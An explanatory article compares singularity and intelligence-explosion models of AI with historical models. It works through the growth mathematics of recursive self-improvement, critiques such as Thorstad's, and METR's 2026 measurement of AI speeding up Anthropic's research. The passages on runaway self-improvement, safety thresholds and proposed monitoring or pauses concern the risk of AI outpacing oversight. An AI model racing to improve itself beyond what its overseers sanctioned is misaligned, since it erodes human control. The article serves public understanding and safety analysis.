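# The Singularity and Historical Change as Competing Models of the Future of AI

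## What the two kinds of model claim

An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems that design better AI systems. The singularity, a looser idea, is a point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that nobody living before it can foresee life afterwards. Many people who build, fund or write about AI use one or both ideas to explain where it is heading. Their critics prefer historical models, which reason about AI's future from the causes and pace of past technological and institutional change. Some critics add that the singularity is a bad forecast and deserves study mainly as a belief.

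Both views had prominent defenders in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said on 17 October that the singularity had begun, speaking at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. Five months earlier, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi had dated the singularity to the Industrial Revolution, two centuries ago, and described AI as a later stage of the same upheaval.

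In *Import AI 477*, the newsletter issue that prints his lecture, Clark (2026) bases the claim on what AI could do for science. He argues that for half a century most countries have employed more and more researchers and got less from each, and that AI could reverse this. Training a new cohort of specialists takes ten or fifteen years, whereas a company can copy an AI system as many times as it has computers to run the copies. The world has about ten million scientists, and Clark asks what happens when they direct a billion virtual ones. His evidence is mostly test results. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2 percent in November 2024 to 94 percent. On TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties. Its score rose to 49 out of 50 because the experts rechecked their own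 answers and found errors in several of them.

Clark also cited one of Anthropic's internal economic models, in which US output rises from just over $30 trillion now to $44 trillion by 2030, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026). That is growth of 9 or 10 percent a year. Clark said it would require AI to become able to complete a broad range of tasks on its own and to diffuse quickly. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions, including the reorganisation it requires, and many historical critics expect delays at this stage. Clark expects some delay too. He warned that a flood of proposed drugs is of little use if only a handful ever get a trial. Drug testing would then be a bottleneck, a necessary task that does not speed up and so limits the whole process. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments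 to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) discusses the lecture alongside an IMF staff note that likewise ties the economic gains to infrastructure and adoption.

### Good's argument

Muehlhauser (2012) traces the reasoning behind the intelligence explosion to Alan Turing and the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked together on wartime code-breaking. Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and Good wrote of an "explosion" in 1959. Good (1962) guessed that a machine as intelligent as a small lizard would lead to one as intelligent as a baby, at many times the expense, and that a little more money would then buy a "baby Newton". People could teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

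The best-known version is that of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
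5. The result is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He left the fourth step unstated, though the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument depends on it.

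If the machine in step 1 exists, steps 2 and 3 follow almost by definition. The argument can fail at step 4. If an ultraintelligent machine needed ten years to design a successor that was only 1 percent better, steps 1 to 3 would all hold, but nobody would call the result an explosion. The outcome therefore depends on two quantities that Good did not supply. One is the returns to research, meaning how much further progress a given increase in research effort produces. The other is the generation time, meaning how long it takes to complete the loop once.

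Philosophers have since stated the argument more clearly, but they have not filled that gap. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* restates the argument as a chain of premises, which the LessWrong entry *intelligence explosion* lists: there will be AI, and if there is AI, there will be AI beyond the human level, each "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that blocks the sequence, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers (2012) expected superintelligence within centuries if there were no defeaters. This claim is much weaker than Clark's, though the two rest on similar reasoning.

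Good was bolder about dates. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and that the builders would first need to understand the human brain better. The date was wrong, and engineers built the language models of the 2020s without the theory of memory and meaning that he proposed. Neither error damages his argument, which is about what happens once the machine exists, but for the same reason the argument gives very little help in predicting when that will be.

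Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI does part or all of the work of building its successor. The singularity model starts from a machine better than people at everything, but the loop can begin long before that. Ord uses the term broadly enough to cover cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way. Clark reports that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. That is evidence of the loop, but only weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, because more code need not mean proportionally better AI.

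### Four meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" is harder to define. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a count of nine overlapping senses. Arguments about AI rely mainly on four of them.

**Accelerating change.** The historian Henry Adams and the mathematician John von Neumann both described accelerating progress that did not depend on a superhuman machine. In 1904 Adams generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. By 1909, as Fisher and Severini recount, he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Von Neumann made a similar remark in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. He said that ever faster progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

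**A limit to prediction.** Vernor Vinge (1993), a computer scientist and novelist, thought in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would get merely "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He argued that animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations much faster than we do would differ from us as much as we differ from animals, and we could not expect to understand what they did. He therefore defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new ..." He allowed several routes to it besides AI, including computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers,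 and biological improvement of the brain.

Clark quoted that definition in Bangkok, but it fits badly with the rest of his lecture. If every model must be discarded, he cannot also use one to put US output at $44 trillion in 2030. He describes something closer to von Neumann's accelerating change, driven by AI.

In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the singularity as a merger of human and artificial intelligence. He expected it in the mid-2040s and presented it as one stage in a history of the whole universe. In his account, people keep up with the machines by becoming part of them.

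**A mathematical infinity.** In the relevant mathematical sense, a singularity is a point where a quantity reaches infinity in finite time. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size so steeply that the curve approaches infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Physicists often take a singularity in their equations as a sign that the model must break down earlier and that something unmodelled takes over, and he suggests reading growth models of AI in the same way. Predicting an infinity is therefore no objection to a model if its curve fits a large range of capabilities before it breaks down.

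Any of these can happen without the others. AI capability could rise explosively for two years and then level off at some physical limit, which would be an intelligence explosion in which nothing becomes infinite. People could merge with their machines over a century of steady growth. Yet writers have often treated the terms as synonyms. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, present "the Singularity" of Vinge and Kurzweil as a later name for Good's explosion, and Chalmers defines a singularity as an intelligence explosion. Readers can then mistake evidence that science is accelerating for evidence of a runaway in AI design, and critics who refute Kurzweil's merger may think they have also answered Good.

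### What a historical model is

To build a historical model, a forecaster first chooses a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one. Two reference classes are the most common.

One historical case is the Industrial Revolution, understood as a rupture. On this account, new machines and new social technologies together transformed society. Social technologies are systematic ways of organising relations among people, such as markets and bureaucracies. Someone who reasons from this case can expect AI to change life as deeply as singularity writers do, but over decades, through institutions, and with very different effects on different groups.

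The other is the slow diffusion of general-purpose technologies, such as steam power or electricity, which people use across the economy and which prompt further inventions. Their benefits tend to arrive late because firms must first reorganise their work around them. A forecaster who starts from this pattern expects a long delay between AI showing an ability in a test and the effects appearing in national income. The two forms are compatible, since a transformation can be both deep and slow, but they address different questions, so support for one is not automatically support for the other.

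Singularity writers also appeal to history. Adams cited coal output, Vinge cited the rise of humankind, and Kurzweil extrapolated from decades of progress in microchips. The two sides disagree over whether AI is comparable to past technologies. Singularity writers argue that AI, unlike the steam engine, could design its own successors. If it takes over invention, they say, the pace of earlier revolutions is a poor guide, because human inventors set it. Those who compare AI to past technologies reply that invention is only one task among many. Factories, courts, hospitals and training schemes set the pace of the rest, and AI does not automatically speed them up.

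Fisher and Severini conclude that the disagreement over whether AI will transform society is mainly philosophical, concerning history and technological change, and only secondarily about the technology itself. They trace it to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what period a prediction should cover, and what path technologies follow in the long term. That was a reasonable description in January 2025, but it is less complete now because researchers can measure some of what the two sides used to assume, including how much AI speeds up AI research.

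### Four tests for a model

An explanatory model of AI's future is useful to the extent that it includes a cause people can check, predicts something its rivals do not, can turn out wrong, and helps people decide what to do. Neither kind of model easily meets all four criteria.

Good explained causes better than Adams did. Adams extended a curve without giving a mechanism, while Good proposed one, AI designing AI, that outsiders can look for in laboratories. Historical models can also include causes, such as the cost of retraining staff or rebuilding a production line, but precedent alone ("it took electricity decades") doesn't identify a cause.

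Distinct predictions are harder to find than either side tends to admit. Someone who believes in slow diffusion can accept that AI can pass a physics test, so the rise from 2 to 94 percent on FrontierMath does little to separate the two views. It counts against a different group, the people who thought AI would stay weak at mathematics. Evidence that each round of AI-assisted research makes the next one faster, or that output grows much faster than it did after earlier technologies, would separate the views better. The $44 trillion figure is a prediction of this type, but it depends on two conditions. If output in 2030 is far lower, a defender can blame slow diffusion and keep the rest of the model.

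Both models can be stated in ways that make them hard to prove wrong. Vinge at one point gave clear conditions under which his forecast would fail. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and he described a world in which it would never come. In that world, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the complex design work that further progress required. The computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". Ten years earlier, however, he had written that the technical process leading to the singularity could not yet be predicted and was "not important", as Fisher and Severini report. A claim in that form is almost impossible to refute. Historical models have the same weakness. A forecast that AI's effects will be messy, uneven and slower than enthusiasts hope will fit nearly any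 outcome, unless the forecaster says how slow.

Finally, the models differ in how they can guide decisions. For people who take the feedback loop seriously, Ord lists options such as monitoring, limits on monthly capability growth, enforced pauses at set levels, and bans on some approaches. Clark asks governments to build laboratories and robotic equipment and to write "unusual and serious rules" for AI companies. A historical model points towards institutions, training and adoption. Vinge's limit to prediction, taken literally, offers no guidance about life after the singularity. He thought people could at most influence the initial conditions, and he compared this to nudging an avalanche.

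### Three criticisms that need separate answers

Critics of the singularity make at least three different claims, often in the same paragraph.

The first criticism is that the intelligence explosion will not happen. Supporting it requires evidence about returns to research, generation times and bottlenecks. The second is that the idea makes a poor forecast because it has produced bad dates or predictions too vague to use. A critic can show this from the record without knowing whether the explosion will come. Good's forecast of a twentieth-century machine failed, but a similar machine may still arrive. The third is that the social life of those who hold the idea explains it best. On this view, people believe in the singularity because of their community, their money or their hopes, and perhaps because it resembles apocalyptic belief, the expectation that the present order will soon end and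 be replaced by a radically different one.

The third claim is the least relevant to whether the idea is true, since people can believe a true thing for bad reasons. People on any side can also make it. In the material Fisher and Severini collect, the investor Marc Andreessen attributes warnings about AI to naivety or self-interest. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres attribute techno-optimism to political ideology. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, says his own worry comes partly from being "mildly depressed".

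Still, the social explanation somewhat weakens arguments from authority. If AI researchers expect a singularity because of the people around them, their confidence adds no evidence beyond the reasons they can give. Clark concedes part of the problem when he describes himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and a principal agent behind it. A listener in Bangkok had reason to discount his confidence because of this dual role, but would still have had to account for the 49 physics problems.

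## How self-improvement could become an explosion

Good did not say how much each improvement would help with the next one, but economists already have an equation for growth that feeds on itself. Let A be the capability of AI. Then

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r determines how strongly that speed depends on present capability. Doubling A doubles the speed if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1.

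Small differences in r have enormous effects. Set k and the starting value of A to 1, and count time in years:

| r | A reaches 10 after | A reaches 100 after | A reaches 1,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 18 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 0.9 years | 0.99 years | 0.999 years |

If r is 1, growth is exponential, and every tenfold rise in A takes 2.3 years. If r is 0.5, A still rises forever, but each tenfold rise takes about three times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each takes a tenth as long as the one before, so infinitely many tenfold rises fit into a single year, and A would be infinite by the end of it. This is hyperbolic growth, and under this equation any r above 1 eventually leads to a mathematical singularity.

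### Where r comes from

Ord derives r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of technology in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and measures how much is lost when added researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. The last parameter, β (beta), measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

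If the number of researchers stays fixed, the power on A is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get at all harder to find. Progress then can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that real technology had grown exponentially because it allowed the population to keep growing, which supplied more researchers.

AI offers a much quicker way to get more researchers. Suppose that AI can already do research as well as a person, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The AI workforce is then computing power, C, multiplied by A. A company that doubles A can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting L = C × A into Jones's equation and holding C constant leaves A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. So

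r = 1 + λ − β

and the loop explodes if λ is greater than β. In other words, the extra researchers have to add more than the growing difficulty takes away.

If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.3, and each doubling of A takes 19 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (a thousandfold increase) take 4.7 years, twenty (a millionfold increase) take 5.2, and the curve becomes vertical after 5.3. If β is 1.0 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before. Ten doublings then take 20 years, and twenty take a century. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so that alone can't rule out an explosion.

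The formula also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research labour, which is the default assumption in *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025). When Kirk-Giannini announced the paper on an online forum, a commenter objected that copies of one AI are not like newly hired people, who each bring their own ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that if a machine duplicated a talented engineer called Ava, her copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that kept hiring strangers would get less able people on average as it used up the pool of talent. The commenter accepted that a few Avas would be fine, but thought that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. The dispute matters because if research labour grew only as the 0.6 power of efficiency, r in the explosive case would fall from 1.3 to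 0.98, and there would be no explosion.

Another limitation of this derivation is that A doesn't represent intelligence. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, because it ends with a vast number of researchers who are each about as good as a person. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also direct some of its effort towards becoming more intelligent. But he adds that an actual intelligence explosion still needs to be modelled.

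### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

A simpler example shows how endless growth could fit into a few years. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over the research that keeps it doubling. After the first two years, the AIs run on machines twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling. The doubling after that takes half a year. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings would take only four years.

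Ord credits this model to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, but the series is a simplification that Yudkowsky had written out in much the same form in 1996. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) did a more detailed calculation, in which the cost of computing halves every four years, and then every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. The date of the infinity depends on spending, though a hundredfold difference shifts it by less than two decades. If investors spend enough each year, at the starting year's prices, to add as many artificial researchers as there are humans in the field, the equations reach infinity in under five years. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

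Like Ord, Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and he settled instead on a scientific community a hundred times as large as the human one. He also thought that known technologies could keep costs falling for several more orders of magnitude, but that expecting them to fall further rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past."

Chalmers calls this process a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because faster hardware alone only makes the same researcher think faster. The two could reinforce each other. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. Both speed and intelligence would then exceed any finite level within four years.

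The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes. In each of those periods, somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

### Why the loop has to keep getting shorter

The growth equation treats A as rising smoothly, but real self-improvement happens in steps. A company trains a model, the model helps build its successor, and the successor contributes nothing until it works. Ord reworked the mathematics to include these steps and found that the conditions for a singularity changed.

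In the earlier case where r is 2, A became infinite after one year. If A instead improves only once a year, by the amount A² that the rule gives for its current level, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches 3,263,442 after five years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite and will be every year after that. A stays finite under any rule, however steep, if the generation time never falls below some minimum, because only finitely many steps then fit in before any given date and each step adds a finite amount.

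A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds of the loop in a finite time. Ord proves that one occurs exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up to infinity.

Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to two years, so they meet the condition that total time be finite. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, and their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total is finite. A gain of just 1/n in the nth round is then enough for a singularity, although it would arrive only after about a century.

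Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. It takes decades to design a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, and months to design a better main training run. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software around the model, in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. He concludes that the default outcome is growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. The usual equation, A to the power r, cannot produce this kind of growth.

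He also describes a plausible course for an explosion. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human researchers. It accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls from human towards machine timescales. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth settles into a much faster exponential and eventually flattens out below some ceiling.

Experiments are one reason to expect a minimum generation time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) defines a more intelligent system as one whose ideas pass their tests more often, given the same knowledge and computing budget. Such intelligence avoids wasted experiments but doesn't shorten the rest. If one idea in ten works, a researcher that always picks a good idea progresses about five times as fast as one that picks the best idea a tenth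 of the time and otherwise guesses. As good ideas become rarer, the advantage rises towards a limit of tenfold. Luuk gets this limit by assuming that every test takes a fixed time. AI companies can run many tests at once and find cheaper ones, so the tenfold limit probably doesn't apply to them, but they still have to wait for results.

Ord's theorem weakens the claim that AI is heading for a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but it weakens the case for Good's explosion much less. If A went from 1 to 3 million in five years, the growth would be explosive in practice, although the curve never became vertical. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress every year and bring many of the same dangers.

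### The problem of measuring intelligence

Researchers who want to model intelligence instead of efficiency have no agreed way to measure intelligence. Many people in AI judge a system by how many kinds of task it can do. The researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system could do well on tests because of its enormous amount of training rather than its intelligence.

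Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still need to choose a scale for measuring progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, which looks like steady and unexciting progress. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured in odds. Both descriptions are correct, so it may be impossible to say whether AI is improving faster than exponentially until somebody chooses a scale.

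Whether AI is heading for a singularity depends less on this choice of measure. If A goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. But this holds only for measures that must go to infinity together, and some popular measures can do so alone. One is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a system completes in half of its attempts. As Ord points out, a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in the test. It could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

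Chalmers tried to avoid the word "intelligence". His argument requires only an ability, G, that amplifies itself. This means that people can build systems with more G than they have, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. Programming skill is a candidate. If both conditions hold, G would explode, and so would any other ability that rises with it.

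This is an improvement, because programming skill is easier to test than intelligence. But it leaves open which other abilities would improve along with programming, and Chalmers accepts that this is a substantive question. Ord gives a reason to doubt that they all would. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists. An explosion in programming skill might then do little to improve an AI's skill at diplomacy, for example.

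### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

In Chalmers's last premise, AI that is already more intelligent than any human designs AI that is better at design than itself, and each new AI does the same until the series reaches superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The step from self-improvement to explosion depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence rises a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it began. Chalmers considers diminishing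 returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type. He answers that even small differences in intelligence between people seem to have large effects, since Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing of importance.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the Turing example can't support so much. It is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and sceptics don't deny that returns can be high at the start. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only until superintelligence arrives, but that could still take dozens of generations, and a single early example is not evidence about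 the later ones.

Thorstad's broader complaint is that the evidence is too weak for such extraordinary growth claims. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom gets this result by assuming that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent, which amounts to setting r at 2. He supports the assumption by supposing that AI capacity doubles every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, in line with the history of computer chips and software. But the effort behind chips was far from constant. Thorstad cites economists who found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that companies kept up the pace only by spending vastly more. Thorstad is clearly right on this point, which removes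 the main historical support for r = 2.

His other objections are less decisive.

**Ideas get harder to find.** A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems, so replacing human researchers with AI won't remove it. In the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper, Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI replied that standard growth models produce hyperbolic growth even with strongly diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most economically useful work and its output can pay for more AI workers. The case above with β at 0.5 shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Thorstad answered that he never called diminishing returns decisive, only one of several reasons for doubt that a good argument would have to overcome. That is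 fair, but the drug figures give his doubts little support. They are evidence that β is above zero, and an explosion fails only if β is at least as large as λ.

If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the remaining tenth becomes a bottleneck, and the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Another commenter on Harris's summary thought that researchers could often work around a shortage. If they lack data, for instance, they can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. Even a bottleneck that held progress to ten times its old speed would allow the decade of progress per year that worries Ord.

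**Physical limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly risks overheating. Chalmers had already accepted that physics sets limits, but he thought it unlikely that the human brain is anywhere near them. If he is right, intelligence could rise a great deal before reaching those limits. Thorstad argues more convincingly that growth could slow long before then, while engineers look for ways around each shortage of energy, capital or materials.

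**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Thorstad cites a survey of five fields, including chess, Go and weather prediction, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and that few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Both points are evidence against inferring gains in intelligence directly from gains in hardware. But the chess and Go results are Elo ratings, and a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, so part of the contrast comes from the choice of scale.

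The defenders have since made some concessions. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong version, using data on machine learning and their own mathematical model. The paper *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more, concluding that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities quickly in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's objections are strong against Bostrom's scenario of infinite intelligence in eighteen months, but much weaker against a few years of very fast progress that then levels off.

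### Which quantities to measure

Most of these disagreements are about the values of certain quantities. Researchers would need to measure λ and β for AI research itself, since estimates from chip and drug research may not apply well to it. They would also need to know how much an extra copy of an AI adds to the work, and what share of the research process AI does not speed up.

A single estimate of r can't show whether a singularity will occur. Ord shows that a loop can look explosive for a while and then fizzle out, or look weak and later take off, because a singularity depends on the whole future course of A. Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming either. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential, but capability would never reach infinity in finite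 time.

Measurement error makes this worse near the threshold. With r at exactly 1, A in the first table would reach about 22,000 after ten years. With r at 1.01, it would reach about 38,000. Rough tests of AI capability could easily miss that difference, even though only the curve with r at 1.01 ever becomes vertical, after a century. Existing estimates of r for software research have error ranges wide enough to include both outcomes.

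Generation time may be easier to track. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report it, especially for the main training run and the later reinforcement learning stage, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Outsiders would need the start and end dates of each round to tell whether the loop is getting shorter, but they would not have to agree on a definition of intelligence first.

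## What measurements of AI-assisted AI research show

METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, had staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration.

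If METR is right, the self-improvement loop exists and already has a measurable effect. METR's figures are compatible both with a runaway, in which each gain in capability keeps bringing the next one sooner, and with a speed-up that stops growing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Its main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other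 reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges that progress is about twice as fast, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later growth look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

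METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which is roughly 1 plus 80 percent of the extra 0.9. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

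Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. They also include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so readers have to trust METR on the 80 percent figure. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

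Three other facts affect how much to trust the assessment. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work. METR took no payment for the assessment.

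Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in a public document in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, with the caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the private indicators.

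The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, notes that the model card for Gemini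 4 Argon lists Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

### How much faster the researchers are working

If the pace of progress has doubled, AI must have made researchers more than twice as fast, because research also depends on computing power, which AI has not sped up. Estimates of how much faster they have become differ widely.

One approach starts from code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) asked what eight times as much code would mean for research, using an analysis with which some METR colleagues disagree. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI does nothing for the other half of the job. In the simplest economic model,

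research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or 2.83, times as productive. To get from researchers to overall progress, Kwa borrows an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

overall speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With computing power unchanged, a 2.83-fold rise in labour gives a 1.77-fold speed-up. Doubling the overall speed would take a 3.5-fold rise in labour. Kwa wrote this in July and guessed that Anthropic might reach that point within the next year or so.

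The amount of code is a weak measure of productivity because AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same function. A METR trial from early 2025 suggests about 1.8 times as many, though with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this lowers the estimates to 4.4 times as much code and researchers who are about twice as productive. People also ask AI for software they would not otherwise have written, such as Kwa's example of a web page for viewing long AI runs, which is pleasant to have but adds little to research. Allowing for problems like these, Kwa's central estimate is that researchers are about 2.5 times as productive.

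Cotra starts from the other end, with the doubling of progress, and works backwards:

1. Part of the growth in capability comes from larger training runs, and these have not sped up. Algorithms must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Researchers need experiments to find better algorithms. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that amount, or four to nine times.
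3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, the necessary speed-up in labour may be about tenfold.

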